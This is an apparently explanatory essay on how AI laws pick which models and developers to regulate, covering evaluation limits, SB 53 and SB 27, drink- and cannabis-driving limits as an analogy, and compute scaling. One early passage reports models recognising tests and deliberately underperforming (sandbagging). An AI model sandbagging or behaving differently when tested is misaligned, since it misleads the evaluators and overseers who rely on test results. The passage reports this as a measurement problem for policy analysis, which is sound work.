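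A test result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure, but over ten independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). An attacker who can recognise a good answer will keep trying, so a test that stops after one attempt will make the model look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

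Small changes to a test can also matter. When Anthropic updated its virology test to suit newer models, Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59 and Opus 5 from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their order. The reversal made no practical difference because both models were far above the experts' average. But a change of that size could decide the result for a model just above a cutoff, such as Mythos 5.1, which scored 0.81 against a cutoff of 0.80.

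Models may also recognise that they are being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* discusses evidence that this earlier model could often tell a test from real use, even when it didn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its misalignment work that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. For many of its biology tests, Anthropic uses a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. That version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or did badly on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions, but if it is wrong, the tests understate how dangerous the model is.

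The final judgement then belongs largely to the company that wants to sell the model. A capability threshold under a company's own framework works somewhat like the doctor's opinion in early drink-driving cases, but the people giving the opinion work for the company being assessed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The company must obtain a full outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. It must also arrange an outside review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one. Crossing CB-2 does not by itself require either review.

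A company can also change what it has promised to do when a model crosses a threshold. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations if others don't. Its reason is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. That may be true, but the consequence of crossing a threshold now depends partly on what competitors do.

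### Outside testers, precaution and a first filter

The most natural reply is to have somebody else run the tests. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR looked at whether the model was speeding up AI research, not at biology, and did not aim to check whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. This is useful evidence from people with less at stake, but it is far from an inspection. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The European Commission's power to inspect models and the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are steps towards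 that.

Developers can also reverse the burden of proof by applying the safeguards whenever they can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this with CB-1, and OpenAI took a similar approach to cybersecurity when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. The EU's compute presumption works similarly. Developers gain less from weak testing under such rules, because a weak test rules out little. This holds only if someone other than the developer decides whether the tests were good enough.

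A compute filter can help with timing, because a developer knows before training that it will have to test. But the filter leaves out small, dangerous models, which are what made capability thresholds attractive. In the earlier invented example of 500 models, 470 fell below the compute threshold and one of those was dangerous. Full evaluations of all 470 would cost $470 million. Running a $10,000 automated test on each would cost $4.7 million and might find the dangerous one.

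Cheap tests may not be good enough. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the CB-2 decision depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Anthropic plans to drop the automated DNA-screening test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a laboratory. A cheap test could still identify models that deserve a closer look, and supporters of compute thresholds want to use compute only for that purpose.

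Violations are easier to prove if the law focuses on what the developer did, as SB 53 does when it holds large developers to their published frameworks. Anthropic has put its two biological thresholds into the framework it uses to comply. OpenAI (2026) has published a similar document that applies parts of its own framework to the Californian and European rules. California's attorney general might struggle to prove that a model had reached CB-2, but could much more easily prove that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run. But breaches of precise promises are easier to prove, which gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Legislators could reduce this incentive by requiring each developer to publish, before testing begins, the results that would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold.

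## The case for regulating developers by their size

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to capability triggers because a law that covers only models found to be dangerous gives developers a reason not to look hard for danger. They also expect training compute to become a worse proxy for risk. They propose that the law cover large AI companies, whichever models those companies are building, and suggest yearly research spending as one possible trigger.

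### Risks outside any single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that discovers a much better way to train models but guards the secret badly. A foreign government steals it and trains a powerful model of its own. Testing the developer's models would not have prevented this, because the weakness was in its security. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company that fails to vet its staff and hires a saboteur, and one that quietly abolishes an internal safety check.

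Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A company might have a highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each could pass a safety test alone. Or the company might run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to reach the regulatory threshold. It might also use its best model to trade on financial markets without ever releasing it, in which case the danger would depend partly on the company's other systems and staff.

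Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, since a model in wide use needs constant monitoring for new kinds of attack. American law regulates drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes the pill riskier. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, which is why much of banking law applies to the bank itself.

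Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, and a law that requires a report on each new one has to specify which changes make a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have developers report at regular intervals on any major new abilities they have found in their systems, and report separately on decisions likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

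These are good arguments about what the law should require, but they don't settle which companies it should cover. Legislators could regulate the whole of any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this would bring many of the same benefits, but they prefer a trigger based on company size for practical reasons. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do. Legislators can track a company's spending more easily than its training methods. A high threshold also spares start-ups and saves the time of the few officials who understand the technology.

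### What revenue and research spending measure

A company's revenue gives some idea of how widely people use its products and whether it can afford a safety team, but it is a poor guide to what its models can do. Research spending is a better indicator of danger, because a developer has to pay for chips and researchers before it has a powerful model, even if nobody buys the result.

Companies already record both figures. Revenue goes into tax returns and, for listed companies, into published accounts that outside auditors check every year against contracts, invoices and bank records. Auditors can do this without access to the models or any judgement about machine learning. Counting compute raises newer questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the count should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed. Accountants argue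 about revenue too, such as when to record the income from a three-year contract, but they have detailed rules for settling these questions.

Research spending is harder to audit because only some of it counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the last calendar year, or plans to in this one, on developing broadly capable models meant to match or surpass typical human reasoning. A company that spends $1.8 billion on AI would be covered if 60% of that spending fits the description ($1.08 billion), but not if 50% does ($900 million). Someone has to decide how to divide the salary of an engineer who works on both research and products, or the cost of chips that serve customers by day and run experiments at night. An auditor can check whether the company followed its own method, but the law has to specify which methods are acceptable.

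A company could also try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick, for instance by asking whether several firms are under common control. They add that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious.

### How SB 53's limit reached $500 million

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches because its heavier duties depend on both revenue and training compute. Those duties largely concern the company. A large developer's safety framework must cover its internal governance, its protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using its models internally. These requirements address some of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, although the security provision concerns the models' trained parameters and would not obviously cover the theft of a training method.

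In early July 2025, the bill defined a large developer by compute alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed amendments that added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue, with the stated purpose of sparing smaller start-ups. The bill's author accepted the amendments. Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal earlier that month.

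By September the limit had risen to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote in a second analysis that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". As further concessions, the bill's author dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to update the definitions. The analysis does not include a reason for choosing $500 million over $300 million or $1 billion. The bill became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

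The September changes weakened the bill for some developers and strengthened it for others. In the July version, a company below the revenue limit had no safety duties, however much compute it had used. The final act gives every frontier developer some reporting duties. For a company with a model above 10^26 operations, the duties became lighter between July and September if its revenue was $300 million, but heavier if its revenue was $50 million.

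### SB 27 and a billion dollars of research

On 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill in California that uses research spending instead of revenue. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is meant to slow down the development of the most advanced AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, report that it covers a "very large frontier developer", which must meet two conditions:

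- It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, counting computing and staff pay.
- It has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

From April 2027, such a company could use only a fixed percentage of its computing for frontier research. After finishing a model, it would also have to wait a set period before using it to speed up its own AI research. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the waiting period. The state's attorney general is a co-sponsor, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), but the legislature has not voted on the bill. Its session begins in earnest on 4 January, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Congress could also override the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a federal discussion draft that would preempt state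 laws on AI model development for three years.

The spending condition would exempt small companies that train a model above 10^25. This matters because the investor David Sacks has attacked a federal draft that uses the same threshold, saying it would eventually cover start-ups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they criticize it mainly because the research cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25. A company could do its research with smaller models, which better training methods keep making more capable. Only spending on models above that threshold counts toward the $1 billion, too. SB 27 is therefore not purely a rule about companies, since a company's duties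 still depend on how much compute went into each model. Lifland and his co-authors recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

They also point out that independent checks of the companies' reports on their computing would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. Until then, it would not help much that the figures are easy to audit.

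### Three developers under three rules

The three companies below are invented. The compute and revenue rules use SB 53's thresholds, and the combined rule requires a company to meet both, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties. The last row adds SB 27's definition and assumes that the start-up spends its entire research budget on models above 10^25.

| | Established lab | Well-funded start-up | Retailer |
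|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $40 million | $30 billion |
| Frontier research spending, past 12 months | $5 billion | $1.4 billion | $60 million |
| Compute rule (above 10^26 FLOP) | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Revenue rule (above $500 million) | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Combined rule (both) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
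| SB 27's definition | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

A threshold based on revenue alone gives the worst result. It covers a retailer whose model answers questions about deliveries, but not a start-up with a model nearly as large as the established lab's. The combined rule excludes the retailer but still doesn't cover the start-up, which under SB 53 would have only the lighter duties. A threshold based on research spending covers the start-up, because investors can pay for a frontier model long before customers do.

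None of the four rules would cover a company with 15 employees and $2 million in revenue that used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model on virus data.

### Small companies with dangerous models

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to SB 53 on these grounds in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. The governor's own experts had already warned in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) that limits based on a developer's general size could miss important small companies and catch huge ones in other industries that were only trying AI out.

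SB 53's compute condition deals with the huge companies but not the small ones. The letter overstated the gap by treating smaller frontier developers as excluded, when they keep the lighter duties. But those duties don't include writing a safety framework or assessing catastrophic risk, so the groups were right about the part of the act that matters most. Size is an especially poor guide to risk when a company publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, because nobody can shut the model down afterwards, whatever the company's size.

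Anthropic, which supported the bill, replied that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. As a large developer, Anthropic gained nothing from the exemption. Its reply is a claim about averages, and it would be weak if powerful models became cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan take that possibility seriously and admit that they have no very good answer to it. Strict controls on who may possess a capable model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would prefer to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and they argue that frontier companies would still need their own rules because new kinds of danger would probably appear there first. Their proposal is best understood as a way to monitor those companies, and the public would need other protection against everyone else.

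### Revenue comes after ability

SB 53 measures a developer's size by its revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a company earns $200 million in 2026, releases a powerful model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion that year. It would not have to publish a safety framework until January 2028, ten months after the release. The original limit of $100 million would have covered the company from January 2027.

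Research spending gives earlier warning. A company with no previous spending that starts spending $150 million a month on frontier research in January would pass SB 27's limit in July. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition would cover it from the start because it includes planned spending. Planned spending is harder to prove than actual spending, but a company that intends to spend $1.8 billion in a year will usually have a budget and chip contracts that show its plans.

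### Whether size limits punish success

Two developers could have equally capable models and revenues of $490 million and $510 million, and only the second would have to write and follow a safety framework. The second developer might fairly complain that it has this duty only because it earns more from its customers.

One reason to regulate developers by size is that safety work has fixed costs. If a framework and its tests cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $50 million. The harm a developer could cause also grows as its systems become more widely used. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies rely on, where one successful attack could cause failures across the economy. This concern supports a threshold based on AI revenue better than it supports the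 one in SB 53, which counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates.

Other critics make the opposite complaint, that such laws protect the largest companies from competition. Mowshowitz answers that SB 27 and AB 1, a companion bill, put meaningful restrictions only on frontier labs, which would place those labs at a disadvantage. That is a good answer if smaller rivals are exempt, though some of them may then choose to stay small to keep the exemption.

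The complaint about punishing success is more serious for SB 27 than for SB 53. Publishing a framework costs a successful company some money, but a cap on research could make it lose its lead. A rival spending $950 million a year would face no cap, and could catch up while a company spending over $1 billion waited to use its own model. Legislators could reduce this disparity by phasing the cap in, so that a company just above $1 billion could use nearly as much of its computing for research as one just below.

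## Do legal numbers follow risk? Alcohol and cannabis limits for drivers

Every American state makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Several also make it an offence to drive with 2 or 5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, per millilitre of blood. Both are per se offences, which require no proof that the driver was impaired. The risk of crashing rises with blood alcohol, but a THC reading is a poor guide to how well someone is driving.

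### Measuring the danger of alcohol

To tell whether drinking makes crashes more likely, researchers need to compare how common it is among drivers who crash and among drivers in general. Suppose 5% of drivers who crashed had been drinking. That would suggest drinking is dangerous if only 1% of all drivers on the road had been drinking, but not if 10% had. Case-control studies make this comparison by testing drivers who have crashed and drivers who passed the same place at the same time of day without crashing.

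A 1964 study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, provided the first good evidence of how drivers' blood alcohol levels relate to crash risk. It found that even moderate levels raise the risk, which grows rapidly from 0.10% (Compton and Berning, 2015, *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*). According to *CDC Grand Rounds*, states began lowering their limits from 0.15% to 0.10% in the 1960s as such evidence accumulated.

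Compton and Berning report on a much later study in Virginia Beach, Virginia. For 20 months, research teams went to crashes at all hours and asked the drivers for breath, saliva and blood samples. A week later they returned to each spot at the same time and tested two comparison drivers going in the same direction. Matching the day and time was important because drinking varies so much over the week. Among the comparison drivers, 1.9% had alcohol in their breath on weekdays during the day, compared with 9.4% on weekend nights.

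| Alcohol level | Drivers in crashes | Comparison drivers | Odds of a crash compared with sober drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,185 | 6,681 | 1 |
| Below 0.05% | 55 | 138 | 0.8 |
| 0.05% to just under 0.08% | 18 | 23 | 1.6 |
| 0.08% or more | 95 | 26 | 7.7 |

The last column follows from the counts. For the bottom row, it is:

**(95 ÷ 3,185) ÷ (26 ÷ 6,681) ≈ 7.7**

The bands are wide, so Compton and Berning also fitted a curve to the individual readings and adjusted it for age and sex. It gives these risks, where a sober driver's risk is 1:

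| Alcohol level | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash risk | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 12.2 | 23.3 |

On this curve, going from 0.079% to 0.08% raises the risk by about 2%, and so does going from 0.08% to 0.081%. The curve is smooth partly because curves of this type can't have a jump. The raw data include only 18 crash drivers between 0.05% and 0.08%, too few to detect a small jump. But there is no biological reason to expect one at 0.08%.

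The curve's direction is more certain than the size of the risks it shows. An earlier study in California and Florida put the risk at 1.38 times a sober driver's at 0.05% and 2.69 times at 0.08%, according to *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022). A European study of drivers who were killed or seriously injured put it at 5 to 30 times for levels between 0.08% and 0.12%. Two-thirds of the Virginia Beach crashes damaged only property, and the researchers left out anyone too impaired to give consent, so their figures probably understate the danger of heavy drinking. The curve also shows drivers at 0.01% having about half the risk of sober drivers, which is more likely to reflect chance, or a difference in who drives after one drink, than a benefit of alcohol.

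Lowering the limit from 0.08% to 0.05% in Virginia Beach would have covered 18 more of the drivers who crashed and 23 more of those who didn't. At a sober driver's risk, about 11 of the 18 would still have crashed, which leaves about seven extra crashes. The same calculation gives about 83 extra crashes among drivers at 0.08% or more. Most of the extra crashes therefore involved drivers who were already breaking the 0.08% limit, and a lower limit can prevent many of them only if it changes those drivers' behaviour too.

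### Utah's move to 0.05%

Utah is the only state to have tried a 0.05% limit. Its legislature passed the law in March 2017, and the limit took effect on 30 December 2018. Thomas and colleagues evaluated it for the federal road safety agency by comparing 2016, the last full year before the law passed, with 2019, the first full year it was in force. Fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven fell by 19.8% in Utah and by 5.6% in the rest of the country. They fell by 3.8% in Colorado and 9.7% in Nevada, and rose by 3.1% in Arizona.

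Supporters of lower limits often cite the fall of nearly 20%, but it includes crashes in which nobody had been drinking. The evaluation's own figures separate the two kinds. (The counts with alcohol are estimates, because the agency uses a statistical model to fill in the levels of drivers whom nobody tested.)

| Fatal crashes in Utah | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one driver had been drinking | 53 | 54 | 59 | 46 |
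| No driver had been drinking | 206 | 193 | 178 | 179 |
| Total | 259 | 247 | 237 | 225 |

Fatal crashes fell by 34 between 2016 and 2019, but crashes involving a drinking driver made up only about seven of that drop. Between 2018 and 2019, fatal crashes involving a drinking driver fell by 13, while other fatal crashes rose by one. We would expect this second pattern if the law worked, but with counts this small, a change of about ten from one year to the next could easily be chance.

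Thomas and colleagues also analysed crashes of every severity, month by month. Total crashes per mile were 11.5% lower than projected from earlier years in the 21 months between the law's passage and its start, and 9.6% lower in the year after it started. They suggest that some drivers changed their habits early, and in a 2018 survey 27% of drinkers thought the limit was already 0.05%. But police had recorded a drinking driver in only about 1.4% of Utah's crashes in 2016. Even if police had missed as many again, and all of these crashes had been prevented, the total would have fallen by only about 3%. Something else must have reduced crashes, or reports of crashes, around the same time. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control for factors such as new driver-assistance technology, and that Utah may not be typical because it has strict alcohol laws and a low rate of drink-driving.

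Other researchers have since used neighbouring states to estimate what would have happened without the law, and they disagree. A publisher's press release, *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026), describes a study by Li, Fell and colleagues that compared counties in Utah with counties in the six surrounding states. Alcohol-related deaths, including those involving drivers well above 0.05%, fell more in Utah, but other deaths did not. This is better evidence than the overall fall in fatal crashes, since a drink-driving law should mainly affect drinkers. But the main comparison again uses only 2016 and 2019. Fatal crashes with and without a drinking driver both fell by about 13% in Utah between those years, according to federal counts, so the result probably depends a good deal on what happened in the neighbouring states.

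Portillo, Sugiarto and Willardsen (2024), in *Drink…Then Drive Away*, used a similar method and found only a temporary fall in crashes, mostly those that damaged property but injured nobody. Insurance claims didn't fall, and the researchers suspect that some drivers who had been drinking stopped reporting minor crashes to the police.

Critics also point to the rise in deaths after 2019. Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) counts 27 alcohol-related deaths in 2019, then 48, 61, 67 and 47 in the next four years. R Street Institute's *Will Cutting the BAC Limit to .05 Really Make Our Roads Safer?* criticizes prominent articles for praising the 2019 figure and ignoring the later ones. The criticism is fair, but the 2019 figure is probably too low, because crash reports didn't have to include a driver's alcohol level until 2020. For 2019 the state counted 26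 fatal crashes with a driver at 0.05% or more, while the federal estimate, which allows for missing tests, is about 41. Both the fall in 2019 and the rise that followed were therefore probably smaller than the state's figures suggest. The pandemic also disrupted driving from 2020, which makes the later years hard to interpret.

Evidence from other places is mixed too. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of 14 American studies in which lowering the limit from 0.10% to 0.08% cut alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths by 5% to 16%. But British researchers found no improvement in crashes after Scotland lowered its limit from 0.08% to 0.05%, according to Streetsblog's *How Utah's New DUI Law Reduced Drunk Driving* (2022). The researchers thought one reason was that the government had paid for publicity but not for more buses and taxis to get people home from the pub.

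Argentina's provinces went further, replacing a limit of 0.05% with zero one after another from 2014. *Not a Sip* (Ramasco, 2025) found no detectable change in road deaths and could rule out a fall of more than 6%. Injuries rose by 5% to 7%. Drivers below 0.05% had been causing few crashes, so the provinces had little to gain from stopping them. Ramasco also suggests that once any alcohol is illegal for drivers, someone who has had one drink has less reason not to have more.

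A limit of 0.05% probably prevents some deaths, but the fall of nearly 20% in Utah is a poor estimate of how many. These studies test whether a new limit changes what people do. A driver at 0.08% would be more dangerous than one at 0.05% even if Utah's new limit had changed nothing.

### THC and crashes

The Virginia Beach teams also tested saliva for THC. They found it in 7.6% of the drivers who had crashed (234 of 3,095) and 6.1% of the comparison drivers (379 of 6,190), so the odds of a crash were 1.25 times as high for drivers with THC. But when Compton and Berning adjusted for age, sex and ethnicity, the ratio fell to 1.05, and when they also adjusted for alcohol, it fell to 1.00. The ratio probably fell because many of the drivers with THC were young men, who crash more often anyway.

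This result doesn't show that driving while high is safe. The plausible range runs from 0.83 to 1.22, and the analysis recorded only whether drivers had THC in their saliva, not how much there was or when they had used cannabis. Suppose one in five of these drivers had smoked recently and had twice the normal risk, while the rest had used cannabis much earlier and had normal risk. The group's average risk would then be 1.2 times normal, which is within the plausible range.

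Experiments show more clearly that cannabis impairs driving. In the randomized trial described in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety*, regular users smoked as much as they liked and then drove in a simulator. They drove worse than people who had smoked a placebo, and didn't fully recover for four and a half hours. But the amount of THC in their blood was unrelated to how badly they drove. People seemed to smoke until they felt a similar effect, and reached it at very different blood levels. *Cannabis and Driving in Older Adults* also reports that older drivers drove worse after smoking their usual product, and that their blood THC was unrelated to how badly they drove.

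A legal limit for THC can therefore catch unimpaired drivers and miss impaired ones. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025), in *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol*, asked 190 regular users to give up cannabis for at least 48 hours and then tested their blood. Almost a quarter were at or above the 2-nanogram limit, and 5% were at or above the 5-nanogram limit. One woman had 16.2 nanograms, although she reported using no cannabis for two and a half days. She drove slightly better than average in a simulator. People above each limit drove no worse overall than people below it. Only ten were above 5 nanograms, so that comparison is weak, but 44 were above 2.

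Blood THC limits can also make the opposite error and miss drivers impaired by edible cannabis. *How Do Cannabis Edibles Affect Driving?* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a Toronto trial in which 40 people ate gummies containing up to 20 milligrams of THC. At the highest dose, their cars drifted an extra 3.3 centimetres from side to side on the usual measure of lane-keeping. Earlier research equates an extra 2.4 centimetres with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Yet the participants' blood THC peaked at about 3.4 nanograms, so they could have driven legally under a limit of 5.

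### Why blood works for one drug and not the other

Alcohol dissolves in water and spreads through all the water in the body. It passes easily from the blood into the brain, so once a drink has been absorbed, the blood level is a good guide to the brain level. The liver removes alcohol at a fairly steady rate, and within a day or two it is undetectable. Some people tolerate alcohol better than others, but not by enough to hide the rise in crashes as the blood level goes up.

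After someone smokes cannabis, the level of THC in the blood peaks within minutes. It then drops quickly as the drug, which dissolves in fat, moves into the brain and fatty tissue, although its effects usually last three to five hours. The fat releases THC so slowly that a laboratory may find it in the blood up to 30 days later. The woman with 16.2 nanograms before smoking in the experiment reached 135 within 14 minutes, and five hours later her level was 16.5. A blood test at that point couldn't have shown whether she had smoked that afternoon or several days before.

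When people eat cannabis, they absorb it slowly, and the liver converts much of the THC into another psychoactive compound before it reaches the rest of the body. Blood THC stays low, while the effects can last for eight hours. Blood THC also depends on how often a person uses cannabis. *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance* cites a study in which heavy and occasional users followed the same smoking routine, and THC peaked at about 121 nanograms in heavy users and 49 in occasional users. Heavy users also tend to develop some tolerance, so the person with the higher reading may be less impaired.

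### An arbitrary point and an unsound scale

Fitzgerald and colleagues count six states that nevertheless have per se limits for THC and another twelve that prohibit driving with any detectable amount. Like an alcohol limit, a THC limit makes a breach easy to prove, but exceeding it has little to do with the danger. States without a THC limit can still use evidence of how people drove and behaved to prosecute them for impaired driving, which is harder to prove but more relevant to risk.

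Critics call both 0.08% alcohol and 5 nanograms of THC arbitrary, but the two limits have different faults. The exact alcohol limit is arbitrary, but the scale it sits on is sound, because drivers far above 0.08% are much more dangerous than drivers far below it. A legislature that wants to tolerate less risk can lower the number and know roughly how much risk remains legal. Justice Holmes's defence of line-drawing therefore applies to the alcohol limit.

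The THC limit is a precise point on an unsound scale, and moving it doesn't help much:

| THC limit (nanograms per millilitre) | Regular users over the limit after days without cannabis | Impaired driver at 3.4 nanograms after eating 20 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | Over the limit |
| 2 | 24% | Over the limit |
| 5 | 5% | Under the limit |

Lowering the alcohol limit also covers more people who would have got home safely, but the newly covered drivers are on average more dangerous than those who remain legal. The regular cannabis users in the table were no more dangerous than anyone else. Legislators would need a measure other than blood THC to distinguish them from a driver who has just eaten 20 milligrams.

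A more gradual penalty would not solve the problem either. Kolber's proposal to increase punishment in small steps suits alcohol well, because a driver at 0.15% has about three times the risk of one at 0.08%. With THC, a fine that rose with the reading would be highest for people like the woman with 16.2 nanograms, while someone who had just eaten a strong edible might pay nothing.

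## Does training compute follow capability and harm?

A compute threshold would be as poor a guide to danger as a THC limit if models above it were no more dangerous than those below it. The threshold works only if models trained with more compute are more capable and more capable models can do more harm. The evidence on the first link is much better than the evidence on the second.

### How well compute predicts ability

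In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss of each, or its error in predicting text. They found a scaling law that holds as long as a developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text:

**new loss ÷ old loss = (new compute ÷ old compute)^(−0.05)**

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

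Legislators are concerned with what a model can do rather than with its loss. In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI tested how well compute predicts capability by using smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for a combined score over many tasks and 18 points for a single task. The larger error is the relevant one because legislators are worried about single tasks, such as breaking into a computer network.

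The table below shows five models from the second half of 2024. The compute figures are 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The scores are for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6 × 10^24 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |
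| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 59% |

Meta trained the three Llama models at about the same time and in similar ways, and those trained with more compute scored higher on GPQA. But five months later, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the largest Llama model with less than a tenth of the compute, and Microsoft's Phi-4 beat it with about 2%. GPQA overstates Phi-4's general ability, because the model was good at science but poor at recalling ordinary facts. The EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would cover only Llama 3.1 405B.

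So compute is a good guide for models from one developer at one time, but a much worse one when a regulator has to compare models from several developers, even within the same half-year.

### Why the same ability takes less compute

The first reason is that better training methods get more capability from the same compute. In 2022 DeepMind compared two of its models, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, and Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Estimated from those figures, training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher and 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla scored 68% on a broad exam and Gopher 60%, because DeepMind had found a better way to divide compute between model size and training text. Developers have since found many other ways to reduce the compute needed,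 such as cleaning the training text and using only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba and trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions by its own reasoning model, R1. The smaller model then solved 73% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. When DeepSeek trained the same model by trial and error, without R1's solutions, it solved 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the distillation took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had already used to train the model. Most of the compute behind the improvement went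 into R1, and it isn't part of the smaller model's total unless the law includes it.

The third reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software rewards good answers. It comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect this later stage at all. Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer, and the Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the figures he gives for several OpenAI models:

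| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve performance mainly by pretraining a larger model, and gained 10 points over GPT-4o. With o1, it gained 15.5 points without improving the loss, by adding reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

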